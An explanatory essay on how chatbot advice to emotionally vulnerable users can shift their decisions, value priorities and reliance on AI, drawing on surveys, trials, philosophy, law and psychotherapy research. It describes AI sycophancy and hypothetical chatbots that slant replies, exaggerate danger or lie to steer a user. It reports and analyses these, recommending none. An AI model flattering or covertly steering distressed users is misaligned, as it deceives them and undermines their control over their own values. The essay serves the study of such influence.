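# How AI advice in emotionally vulnerable conversations influences people's values, and how to measure it

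## Personal advice from chatbots and what is meant by values

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. People use them mostly to look things up and get work done, but many also ask them for advice about breakups, family conflicts, grief and loneliness. Researchers have begun to study whether this advice changes what people do, how they judge themselves and others, and what they consider important. They worry most about people who are emotionally vulnerable, such as those who are acutely distressed, lonely or going through upheaval, because they may judge advice less well or rely on it more.

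In one example, a woman has quarrelled with her partner of six years, who has cancelled a holiday for the third time to help his brother. It is past midnight and she has been crying. She describes the evening to a chatbot and asks whether she should leave him. The chatbot has only her side of the story. It replies with several paragraphs that offer some sympathy, comment on the partner's behaviour and raise a few questions for her to think about.

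That reply could affect her decision to leave or stay. It could affect her moral judgement, meaning her verdict on a particular act or person, such as that he treated her with contempt. It could affect her value priorities, meaning the relative weight she gives to different values when making that judgement. Here, loyalty to someone she has promised to stand by conflicts with independence. It could also affect whether she asks the chatbot again next time or calls her sister, as she would otherwise have done.

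These four outcomes can change independently, so researchers need a different question for each. She may leave him without thinking any worse of him, or stay even though she concludes that he behaved badly. She may also stay, think no worse of him, and stop ringing her sister. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) asked participants two to three weeks after a conversation whether they had followed the chatbot's advice, which is a question about decisions. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) asked how inclined people were to take a personal problem to an AI system or to close friends and family, which is a question about choice of adviser. Neither question would show whether anyone's values had changed.

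### How many people ask

Estimates of the share of people who seek personal advice or support from AI range from about one in ten to more than two in three. The estimates probably differ mostly because pollsters asked different questions and surveyed different groups.

For American adults, the lower end looks about right. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that one in ten of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share at 20% for adults under 30, 13% for those aged 30 to 49, 4% for those aged 50 to 64 and 2% for those 65 and older. An Elon University poll from May 2026 covered uses closer to the woman's question. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of American adults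 online had used AI in the past six months for social, emotional or personal purposes, a broad category that included entertainment. Of these, 38% had asked for advice on matters like relationships, friendships or life choices. That is about 10% of adults online, close to Pew's figure, although the questions differ.

The figures for teenagers are harder to reconcile. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that in autumn 2025, 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Gotkine (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, reports a higher share, almost one in five adolescents, for the narrower category of mental health advice. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who use AI, 37% discuss feelings or personal problems with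 it, which is just under a third of all the children in the sample. Among users aged 16 and 17, the share is 48%.

Surveys that ask broader questions report higher figures. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The largest survey covers more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that the polling firm Gallup found 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The advice could have been about something like a phone contract, so the 68% is best read as an upper limit on the share who sought personal advice.

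Conversation records, unlike surveys, do not depend on what people remember or admit. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users, and used a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to find requests for personal guidance. These made up about 6% of the conversations, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, which gives leaving a relationship as an example. Health accounted for 27% of the requests, careers for 26% and relationships for 12%. Relationship advice is therefore the subject of less than 1% of conversations with Claude. This can be true even if 10% of people have asked for such advice at some point, because someone who uses a chatbot every day may ask about a relationship only once.

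Few people choose a chatbot first for personal problems. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. But 16% of the children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10 chose the chatbot, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. Among the adult social and personal users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 59% would rather talk with friends and family and 11% with AI, yet 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. One respondent writes to ChatGPT about frequent arguments with a boyfriend over intimacy, which the respondent never mentions to friends. Another had described a relationship to a chatbot and asked "how to fix it and what did I do wrong".

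### General assistants and companion apps

The woman in the case has probably opened a general assistant, a chatbot for any task from recipes to programming, rather than a companion app, which is built for friendship, romance or emotional company. Replika and Character.AI are well-known companion apps. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Those percentages cover use for any purpose, so they do not establish where the personal conversations took place, but the gap is so wide that most of them are very unlikely to have taken place on companion apps.

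People can also use an assistant as a companion. In the same group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, 19% had given it a name and 16% had customised its personality. The word "companion" in a survey therefore usually describes how people use a chatbot rather than what kind of product it is. A company that sells friendship has different reasons for shaping its chatbot's replies than one that sells general help, so a finding about one product may not hold for the other.

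Both kinds of product run on a large language model, which developers train in stages. They first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text that includes novels, advice columns and forum threads about whether to leave a boyfriend. This model can continue a text but has no settled manner of answering. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and tune it with ratings from people who compare two answers to the same message and mark the better one. Since nobody could rate every answer, developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers people prefer, and they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Some companies also write down principles, for instance that the chatbot should respect a user's right to decide, and have a model grade answers against them. Developers don't normally learn at any of these stages whether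 the woman was better off a year later. A rater judges the reply within minutes and may well prefer a warm one that takes her side. This is one suspected cause of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case warrants.

### Schwartz's theory of values

In everyday speech, "values" can mean moral principles, political opinions or tastes. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for broad goals, such as security, achievement or care for others, that guide a person's choices across many situations. Caring about independence is a value in this sense because it affects choices about jobs and friendships as well as whether to leave a partner, whereas "I was right to leave him" is a moral judgement. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) stresses that a value's importance is relative. Nearly everyone cares about both loyalty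 and independence, but people differ in how much weight they give each when they cannot have both.

Rahman and colleagues use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, the most common choice in this field. The refined version of the theory arranges nineteen values on a circle. Neighbouring values express compatible motives, so people who rate one highly tend to rate the next highly too, while values on opposite sides conflict. Schwartz groups the nineteen values into four higher-order groups, and these into two halves: values with a personal focus, which regulate how people pursue their own interests, and values with a social focus, which regulate how they relate to others.

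| Higher-order group | Values | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to Change | independence of thought, independence of action, stimulation, pleasure | personal |
| Self-Enhancement | achievement, power over people, power through wealth, face (protecting one's public image) | personal |
| Conservation | personal security, security of society, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility | social |
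| Self-Transcendence | being dependable, caring for those close to one, concern for all people, tolerance, protecting nature | social |

Pleasure, face and humility lie on the borders between groups, and researchers differ in where they count them.

Loyalty to a partner belongs mainly under being dependable, and the woman's independence under independence of action. In Schwartz's scheme, dependability and care lie opposite power and achievement, while independence lies opposite tradition, obedience and security, so her two values are not exact opposites. They differ in focus, since independence is personal and loyalty is social. But if she stays because she cannot bear to upset him, or because she believes that couples should not separate, her reason for staying does reflect a value opposite independence, and the conflict is sharper than it would be if she stayed out of loyalty.

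The standard instrument for measuring all this is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR. It consists of 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value. Each describes someone by what matters to them, such as forming their own opinions, and respondents mark how much this person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). They never have to rank abstract words. Some people give high marks to everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's average across all 57 portraits from that respondent's average for each value:

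score for a value = average of its three portraits − average of all 57

Suppose the woman averages 5.3 on dependability, 4.4 on independence of action and 4.2 overall. Subtracting her overall average gives scores of +1.1 and +0.2, so dependability leads by 0.9. If she filled in the questionnaire again after the chatbot's reply and her average for independence had risen to 5.0, the lead would shrink to 0.3. Her priorities would have shifted even though she rated dependability the same and cared about him no less.

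It is unclear whether such a shift would last. A person's value hierarchy, the lasting order of importance among their values, usually changes over years. Value priorities also depend on the situation, and Rahman and colleagues explain that the values active at the moment of choosing best predict the choice. They describe a familiar psychological mechanism in which an idea that someone has just met comes to mind more easily and affects how they read an ambiguous situation, with the effect weakening over time. They cite a review of 25 experiments designed to change people's reported priorities, which had small to medium effects. After one 30-minute intervention, the effects were still detectable four weeks later.

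The interventions in that review steered people openly, for example by having them reflect on named values or making them dissatisfied with their own. A chatbot answering a question about a quarrel will seldom name a value, but it still has to select considerations. Rahman and colleagues point out that a reply can leave the choice to the user and still dwell on one side. In the woman's case, the reply might spend four sentences on the holidays she has missed and one on the six years. She could then decide by the weight she happens to give each consideration that night, and live with the decision for decades, even though her value hierarchy never changed.

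### Trials and effect sizes

Surveys cannot show that a chatbot changed anyone. Unhappy children more often choose a chatbot first, but unhappiness may have sent them there, the chatbot may have added to it, or something else may explain both. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ, apart from luck, only in the condition, and researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to it. Luettgau and colleagues assigned 2,302 British residents to nine conditions. In eight of them, the chatbot discussed the participant's health, career or relationships. These eight varied in how much the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete steps, and whether the chatbot had the participant's personal details. In the ninth, it chatted about hobbies. A friendly conversation on any subject may lift someone's mood, and without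 the hobby group the researchers could have mistaken this lift for an effect of the advice.

Many of these trials are preregistered, which means the researchers recorded, before collecting data, what they would measure and how they would analyse it. At the customary 5% threshold, chance alone makes about one comparison in twenty look "significant". A team that measures twenty things and reports only the one that worked can therefore present a chance result as a finding, and preregistration lets readers catch this.

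Cohen's d expresses the size of an effect as the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around an average. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people whose chatbot had instructions to agree with them rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, and people whose chatbot stayed neutral rated it at 5.70. The researchers report a d of 0.20 for this 0.19-point gap, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring group will outscore a random person from the other group about 56% of the time at a d of 0.2 and about 71% of the time at 0.8, compared with 50% if there is no effect.

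## When influence on a person's values is undue

A trial can show that a chatbot changed someone's decision or priorities, but not that anything went wrong, because people give advice in order to influence. If the woman's sister convinces her that the loyalty has all been on one side, her priorities may shift as much as a chatbot would have shifted them, and few people would object. Philosophers and judges have long tried to define what makes some influence objectionable, and they agree about many clear cases but have not settled on a definition.

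### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

The usual terms for describing influence come from medical ethics. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King asked when a patient's consent is really the patient's own. Someone who persuades gives reasons, and the other person freely accepts the conclusion as her own. Someone who coerces threatens a harm so serious that she cannot resist. Manipulation lies between the two. The manipulator changes her options, her information or her state of mind, and gets a result without convincing her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) retells their example of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor did not coerce the patient, who could have refused, but he did not convince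 him either.

A chatbot has little to threaten anyone with, so the hard part is distinguishing manipulation from persuasion. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong. A belief goes wrong when it is false, an emotion when it does not fit the situation, and attention when it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Under this definition, an honest appeal to emotion need not be manipulative. For example, fear of a violent partner fits the situation. The definition has more trouble with nagging and emotional blackmail, which can work without creating a false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's later version therefore also counts giving in against one's better judgement as a mistake.

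Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence in *Online Manipulation*. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. A one-sided reply to the woman could count as hidden influence, because she doesn't see the considerations it omits. But guilt trips and nagging are rarely hidden, and most people would still call them manipulative. A definition broad enough for both accounts is that manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it.

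Many accounts of manipulation also assume a manipulator with intentions, which a chatbot may not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps those that hold users' attention. The algorithm could arrive at tactics we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that only the designer can manipulate in such a case, or that the word applies loosely. Michael Klenk proposes that influence is manipulative when it is exerted without regard for whether its method reveals reasons to the person. This definition suits chatbots well because a preference model can reward flattery as readily as good reasons.

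Evidence that someone was manipulated also doesn't establish that they lost control over their choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. For example, a flattering reply that the woman sees through is still manipulative, even though it hasn't changed her values or choices.

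### The legal doctrine of undue influence

Courts have dealt with undue influence for more than two centuries, mostly in property disputes. The leading English decision is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland Plc v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), on eight cases in which wives had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. A court asks "how the intention was produced", a phrase from 1807, and will not uphold a transaction if the means were unacceptable. Unacceptable means include threats and taking unfair advantage of a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another. Such a relationship may involve no manipulative act, because one person may already be inclined to agree to whatever the other proposes.

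To prove undue influence, a claimant usually has to show two things (Hill, 2025, *Undue Influence*). The first is that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that he had ascendancy over her. The second is that the transaction calls for explanation because ordinary motives do not readily account for it. The court may then infer that he abused his influence unless he produces evidence to the contrary. Without the second requirement, courts would have to treat every Christmas present from a child to a parent as suspect. In some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law presumes the influence, and the claimant only has to show that the transaction calls for explanation.

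A California statute on the abuse of elderly and dependent adults requires courts to consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*). Emotional distress, isolation and dependency count as evidence of vulnerability. The tactics include affection, haste and control over the victim's contact with others. A departure from what the victim previously intended counts as evidence of an unfair result, but an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence.

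Much of this describes the woman at midnight. She is distressed and alone, the chatbot sounds expert and kind, and she may end up doing something she did not intend that morning. But in the typical case the influencer puts his own interests ahead of those of the person who trusts him, and neither the chatbot nor its developer gains directly if she leaves her partner. The developer may well gain if she stops ringing her sister and brings every later quarrel to the chatbot. The doctrine therefore fits her choice to rely on the chatbot instead of her sister better than it fits her decision about the relationship.

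The law also places duties on parties who did not exert the influence. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), a woman who owned her home outright had begun a relationship when she was emotionally vulnerable. Her partner persuaded her to exchange the home and her savings for a property he was building, and they later took out a joint mortgage of £384,000. The loan's stated purposes included paying off £39,500 of his own debts. The court held that this alone obliged the bank to take a fixed set of precautions, because she was taking on his debt for nothing in return. The bank did not have to judge how vulnerable she was. An AI developer could likewise require set precautions for certain kinds of conversation, without diagnosing each user.

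Critics object that judges decide what "calls for explanation" by their own idea of a normal life. Spivack (2010) argues that in inheritance cases the doctrine keeps property within families, or within relationships that fit preconceived social norms, rather than protecting people's freedom to leave it as they wish. By contrast, the Law Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* finds that English law gives vulnerable people too little protection, and recommends allowing courts to infer undue influence over a will when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. Applying the doctrine to values raises the same dispute, because people agree even less about which values are normal than about which wills are.

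Influence on a person's values is undue when it takes advantage of trust, dependence or weakened judgement, so that the resulting values are not properly the person's own. Applying this definition requires a test of whether values are properly a person's own, and philosophers' work on autonomy, or self-government, suggests several.

### Four tests of whether a changed value is the person's own

**Endorsement on reflection.** Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from desires about which desires to act on. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. On his view, a motive is a person's own if, on reflection, she wholeheartedly wants it to move her. Gerald Dworkin tied autonomy to the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or change them. If the woman now gives independence more weight, the test is whether she endorses that change when she thinks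 it over.

Successful influence can lead a person to endorse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's reflective judgements as much as her everyday decisions. Checking those judgements by further reflection only repeats the problem a level higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* records that Frankfurt later appealed to a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, an absence of restlessness or resistance. This stops the regress but doesn't help identify undue influence, because a person who has been thoroughly won over will feel no restlessness.

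John Christman and Alfred Mele responded by asking whether the person acquired the value in an acceptable way. Christman requires that she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. In *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2020), he adds that her acceptance does not count if it came about under conditions that effectively prevented reflection. A woman meets these requirements if she changes her mind after weighing arguments for a week, but may not if she changes it because she was too exhausted to think of a reply.

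It is hard to say which histories of influence are acceptable. Nobody chooses their upbringing, and most people get their first values from parents who praised, scolded and left things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that a theory is incomplete if it just stipulates that some influences "pervert" a person's reasoning and others do not. One answer is that bad influences make reasoning less sensitive to the reasons there are, but then someone has to decide what those reasons are, and their own values can affect that decision. A test based on history is more practical for chatbots than for upbringing, because chat logs record much of the process word for word.

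**Later regret.** A third test is whether the person later regrets the change. This is easy to apply, but regret depends partly on luck. The woman may regret leaving because her new flat is damp and her friends have moved away, even though the decision was entirely hers.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some choices give people experiences they cannot imagine beforehand and also change what they care about. The standard example is someone deciding whether to have a first child. She cannot know what it will be like for her, and it is unclear whether she should go by the preferences she has now or by those she will have as a parent. Ending a six-year relationship may be a choice of this kind. The woman may be glad of her decision either way, because she may come to prize independence if she leaves or loyalty if she stays. Since she could end up content after following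 either advice, her contentment cannot show whether the influence was proper. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. A chatbot can ask her that question, but it cannot answer it for her.

**Transparency.** The fourth test is whether the influence would last if the person were told how it worked. Suppose someone pointed out to the woman that the reply had dwelt on the cancelled holidays. If she would then give up her new view, the influence probably depended on her not noticing that emphasis. This test follows from the idea that manipulation is hidden influence.

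However, open manipulation passes the test. A guilt trip, for example, can work on someone who knows what is happening. Hill quotes a related point from the House of Lords about independent legal advice, that a person may fully understand what a large gift involves and still make it under another's undue influence. Harmless influence can also fail the test. If a friend praises someone to steady her nerves before an interview, the praise might not work if he explained its purpose.

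None of the tests is sufficient, but they fail in different ways. The endorsement and regret tests rely on the person's judgment after the change, which thorough influence can corrupt. The history and transparency tests examine how the change came about, so their results are harder for the influence to distort, but the tests are also more difficult to apply.

### Does a chatbot wrong the user if its judgement is good?

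Suppose the woman really would be better off leaving, and the chatbot gets her to leave by weighing her values for her. The case that this wrongs her runs as follows:

1. A competent adult has the authority to decide how much weight her own values carry in her own life.
2. Asking for advice does not give up this authority. She is inviting information, arguments and opinions, and the weighing remains hers.
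3. A chatbot substitutes its value judgement for hers when its weighing settles her conclusion and she has no fair chance to notice or reject it.
4. Taking over a decision that belongs to someone else, without her permission, wrongs her even if the decision is a good one.
5. Therefore a chatbot that substitutes its value judgement for hers wrongs her even if its judgement is good.

The argument depends most on premise 4. Massimo Renzo, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends something close to it. He argues that someone who manipulates a friend for her own good is still imposing a goal on her, even though that goal is her happiness. English law is consistent with the premise to the extent that a victim of undue influence need not show that the transaction left her worse off. Sarah Buss argues against this view that the target of manipulation usually still makes her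 own choice, and that much manipulation, such as in courtship, is benign. A defender of the premise can reply that even if the target still chooses, her choice is much less useful to her when it is based on a distorted picture.

Premise 2 is also open to doubt, because people can decide to follow someone else's advice. If the woman types "just tell me what to do", she seems to be giving permission. How much that permission counts depends on her state, since the distress that makes her want to hand over the decision may also make her a poor judge of whether she should. The conclusion also needs to be amended if a chatbot cannot wrong anyone, because then the people who built or deployed it are the ones who wrong her.

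Defenders of frank moral advice accept most of this but deny that it is a reason to withhold an opinion. The philosopher Marcia Baron places manipulativeness at one extreme of a scale. The vice at the other extreme includes withholding advice that might help, or failing to stop a drunk guest from driving home. If a chatbot tells her that her partner is treating her unfairly, gives its reasons and adds that it has heard only one side, it has given her a view she can argue with. It has not substituted anything, so premise 3 does not apply.

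Even an adviser who tries to stay neutral has to choose how to present the options, and that choice can influence the decision. A surgeon has to describe an operation in terms of survival or of death, or choose which to mention first. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. A chatbot that declines to take sides has to make similar choices. The usual reply is that the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse influencing people deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded underground train, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. That does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door.

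Both points are right, and together they narrow the argument. On the narrower argument, a chatbot's influence is undue if it hides how it weighed the reasons or relies on the woman's exhaustion. This includes a reply that seems balanced but has a built-in slant, but not an openly stated opinion. Openness may not be enough, though, when she treats the chatbot as an authority, because she may then accept its opinion before considering any of the reasons.

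### Three cases

In the first case, a user's husband has hit her twice, keeps her bank card and reads her messages. The chatbot tells her that she is in danger and should leave, and where she can get help to do so safely. She defends him and rejects the advice. The chatbot seems to fail the endorsement test, but her rejection may itself reflect her husband's influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think other people can prevent a person's reasoning from being truly her own by destroying her self-respect and trust in herself. This idea is risky because an adviser could use it to dismiss any disagreement. Transparency is a better guide here because the chatbot can state all its reasons without weakening the advice.

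If a chatbot exaggerates the danger to frighten a woman into leaving her partner, it is less clear whether the influence is undue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. It treats as plausible both that the friend is justified on balance and that an honest method would still have been better. A chatbot has a further reason to be honest, because it knows only what the user has typed and may mistake an ordinary quarrel for abuse. If it gives its reasons, she can correct any facts it has wrong.

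In the second case, at one in the morning, a man wants to send his former wife's employer an angry account of her affair. The chatbot suggests that he save the draft and reread it after breakfast, because he may see it differently then. He deletes it the next day and is relieved. The honest version passes all four tests. His decision changed, but his value hierarchy probably did not, since he cared more about decency than revenge before he lost his temper.

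If the chatbot had falsely told him that sending the message was a crime, he would still have deleted it and been just as relieved. Researchers therefore couldn't distinguish the two versions by whether he endorsed or regretted the advice, even if they surveyed him a month later. They would have to read the conversation to find the lie.

The third case is the hardest. For a year, a student who lives with her parents asks a chatbot about family obligations. The chatbot writes a lot about boundaries and her own needs but very little about what she might owe her family. She gradually comes to rank independence above family duty, judges her parents more harshly, moves out, and is glad about all of it. Tests based on endorsement or regret would therefore not flag the influence as undue. If someone showed her how one-sided the replies had been, she might not mind, but she would be judging them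 by values they had helped to form.

What remains is the history of how she changed her mind. If she argued with the chatbot, heard the other side from cousins and friends, and still changed her mind, the change resembles what happens to many students who leave home. If the chatbot was her only confidant and she never noticed the slant, her situation looks more like the relationships of trust that worry the courts, even though no single reply would have seemed suspicious.

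Whoever judges the student's case also has to watch for bias. Autonomy has traditionally suggested independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some feminist thinkers have resisted it as a value for this reason. An observer who equates the two will readily accept a student's move towards independence but suspect a move towards obedience that came about in the same way. Spivack makes a similar complaint about inheritance cases. One safeguard is to imagine the influence running in the opposite direction. If a year of replies that dwelt on family duty and hardly mentioned the student's own needs would count as undue influence, then so should the replies she actually received.

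## How psychotherapy and medicine handle influence on patients' values

A psychotherapy client confides in one trusted person for months and may come away with different values, even if the therapist never argued for any. Many therapists once thought they could prevent this by keeping their own values out of therapy. *An Examination of the Role of Values in Counselling and Psychotherapy* (Dragan, 1974) describes how counsellors in the 1950s tried to deny their values to stay objective, and how more and more of them concluded by the end of the decade that they could not. *Completed Psychotherapies* (Bondy, 1969) quotes a 1953 statement by the American Psychological Association (APA) that psychologists' values "very directly influence the directions taken by" their clients.

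Neutrality failed because a therapist has to choose which remark to follow up, what to call a problem and when to say the client has improved. Dragan argues that every school of therapy has its own idea of "good adjustment", which determines what its therapists count as progress. Clients learn what their therapists value, and those whose therapists care about dreams start reporting dreams. Clients also guess what a silent therapist thinks and may adopt that view, so staying silent doesn't solve the problem.

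Hamilton (2013), in *The frustrations of virtue*, calls the view that therapy is value-free largely discredited, but some clients still hold it. Bascuñán, Martínez and Jiménez-Molina (2023) interviewed 15 expert therapists and 13 former clients in Chile. Only one therapist described therapy as value-free, and the others who did were clients. A client who believes this has little reason to watch for influence, and the same is true of someone who believes a chatbot is neutral.

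### Research on value convergence

Research on value convergence, the movement of one party's values towards the other's, began with David Rosenthal's *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955). Rosenthal tested 12 psychiatric patients' views on sex, aggression and authority before and after treatment, and compared their answers with their therapists'. Patients who improved had moved towards their therapists' moral values, while unimproved patients tended to move away from them.

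With only 12 patients, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study this small can detect only strong relationships and will often exaggerate them. It is also unclear how much the result applies to values in the sense of broad goals. Dragan writes that the participants took the Study of Values, a general questionnaire, but the finding he quotes comes from a test of moral values. Views about sex and authority are closer to moral judgements than to broad goals.

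The psychologist Larry Beutler followed this up in the 1970s and 1980s by treating therapy as a form of persuasion. He and his colleagues compared patients' attitudes with their therapists' before and after treatment. In some of these studies, patients whose attitudes were further from their therapists' at the start changed more, and those who changed more also tended to improve more. Kelly's review *The Role of Values in Psychotherapy* (1990) concluded that convergence is common and linked to improvement.

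The main weakness of this research is that the therapist whose values the patient was adopting often also rated the patient's improvement. Suppose a therapist thinks that adults should put their own needs ahead of their parents' wishes. If a patient comes to agree, the therapist may take this as a sign of recovery, and the study will then find a link between convergence and improvement even if the patient feels no better. Rosenthal's study may have avoided this problem, since independent judges rated the patients, according to an account Dragan quotes. But judges who shared the therapists' idea of good adjustment could have made the same mistake.

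Better ratings would still not show why patients' values changed. People who give extreme answers once tend to give more moderate ones the next time. If therapists' answers lie near the middle, patients will seem to move towards them, and those who started furthest away will seem to move most. Recovery could also change values directly. A depressed patient who starts enjoying life again will become more like healthy people in general, including the therapist.

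Researchers can check for this by also comparing patients with therapists who did not treat them. Bondy describes a 1967 study by Welkowitz, Cohen and Ortmeyer, who found that patients' values were closer to their own therapist's than to those of randomly paired therapists. Part of that similarity may arise because clients who disagree with a counsellor can leave. In a preliminary study, Bondy compared university counsellors' values with those of their clients. Clients who stayed for three or more sessions ranked values about how to behave somewhat as the counsellors did, but the rankings of clients who left earlier did not correlate significantly with the counsellors' rankings.

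For his thesis, Bondy looked for therapists' influence in the conversations themselves. He took twelve random five-minute segments from each of 35 completed therapies, and raters scored every therapist statement for whether it conveyed the values of responsibility or trust. The raters agreed closely, but how often therapists conveyed these values was not clearly related to clients' improvement on a standard personality test. Since he tracked only two values, this is weak evidence that therapists' values make no difference.

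Later findings are also mixed. In a systematic review of psychodynamic therapy, Lingiardi (2018) found that therapists' values and attitudes had small effects on outcomes. The review *Values in Psychotherapy* (1996) associates good outcomes with patient and therapist values that are similar but not identical, whereas Bascuñán and colleagues cite later work that found no significant association between outcomes and the difference in values. Convergence probably happens in some therapies, but these studies can't establish how much of it the therapist causes. A convincing test would randomly assign patients to therapists with opposing values, which few clinics would allow. Such a trial is much easier to run with chatbots, because researchers can give copies of the same model different instructions.

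### How the professions responded

In a 1986 article, the psychologist Alan Tjeltveit examined the ethics of what he called value conversion, in which clients adopt their therapist's values. He was concerned that clients who come for help with a psychological problem have usually not agreed to moral, religious or political instruction, in which therapists have no special competence. He therefore distinguished moral, religious and political values from those related to mental health, which a therapist may have good reason to encourage. In *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy* (1999), he argued that therapists need ethical theory to work out good practice.

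The distinction is helpful but hard to apply. Helping the woman who quarrelled with her partner get to sleep is clearly a matter of health, and telling her that six years together create an obligation is clearly a moral claim, but independence could be a matter of health or a moral value. Bascuñán and colleagues cite researchers who propose using growth in a client's autonomy as a measure of whether therapy has succeeded. By that measure, a therapist might record the student's move away from her family as a recovery.

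Carl Rogers, who founded client-centred therapy, had proposed a stricter solution decades earlier. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (1946), he asked counsellors to reflect clients' feelings back and accept them without approving or disapproving. Counsellors were not to question, interpret, advise, persuade or even reassure. Rogers believed clients treated this way would find their own goals, and he warned against using the method to guide clients while pretending not to.

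But non-directive therapy has values of its own. Rogers assumed that every client has a strong drive to become mature, socially adjusted, independent and productive, which many people would regard as a particular view of a good life. He also admitted that some of his school's early published cases contained traces of subtle direction. Dragan cites the psychologist Charles Truax, who analyzed Rogers's recorded interviews and concluded that therapists like Rogers unwittingly rewarded clients for describing feelings and speaking well of themselves. If so, a therapist can influence a client just by responding more warmly to some remarks than to others.

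A training film from the 1960s shows how this can happen. Gloria, a recently divorced mother, asked Rogers whether she should be honest with her young daughter about her sex life. He declined to answer and kept reflecting her wish to be honest and at ease with herself. She eventually told him she felt he was encouraging her to do what she already wanted, even though he was giving no advice. *Psychotherapy as an Exercise in Value Conversion*, an analysis of Gloria's filmed sessions with Rogers and two other therapists, concludes that attempts to convert patients' values are integral to therapy, but finds less evidence that they succeed.

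Motivational interviewing, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, keeps Rogers's listening but gives the counsellor a goal. With a heavy drinker, the counsellor asks about reasons to cut down, reflects them back and dwells less on reasons to keep drinking. People who hear themselves argue for a change are supposed to become more committed to it. When a counsellor should not favour one outcome, Miller and Rollnick recommend exploring both sides with equal care. A breakup is usually such a case. A chatbot that asks the woman only about the cancelled holidays is steering her towards leaving, even if everything it says is a question.

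Genetic counsellors adopted non-directiveness partly because of the history of eugenics. They help people decide, for instance, whether to have a test during pregnancy or what to do about the result, and many think it is wrong to recommend a choice. But when Susan Michie and colleagues examined transcripts of 131 consultations for *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling* (1997), they found an average of nearly six pieces of advice in each. Some of that advice may have been harmless, such as a suggestion to bring a partner next time, but the finding suggests that an instruction to be non-directive does not guarantee non-directive conversations.

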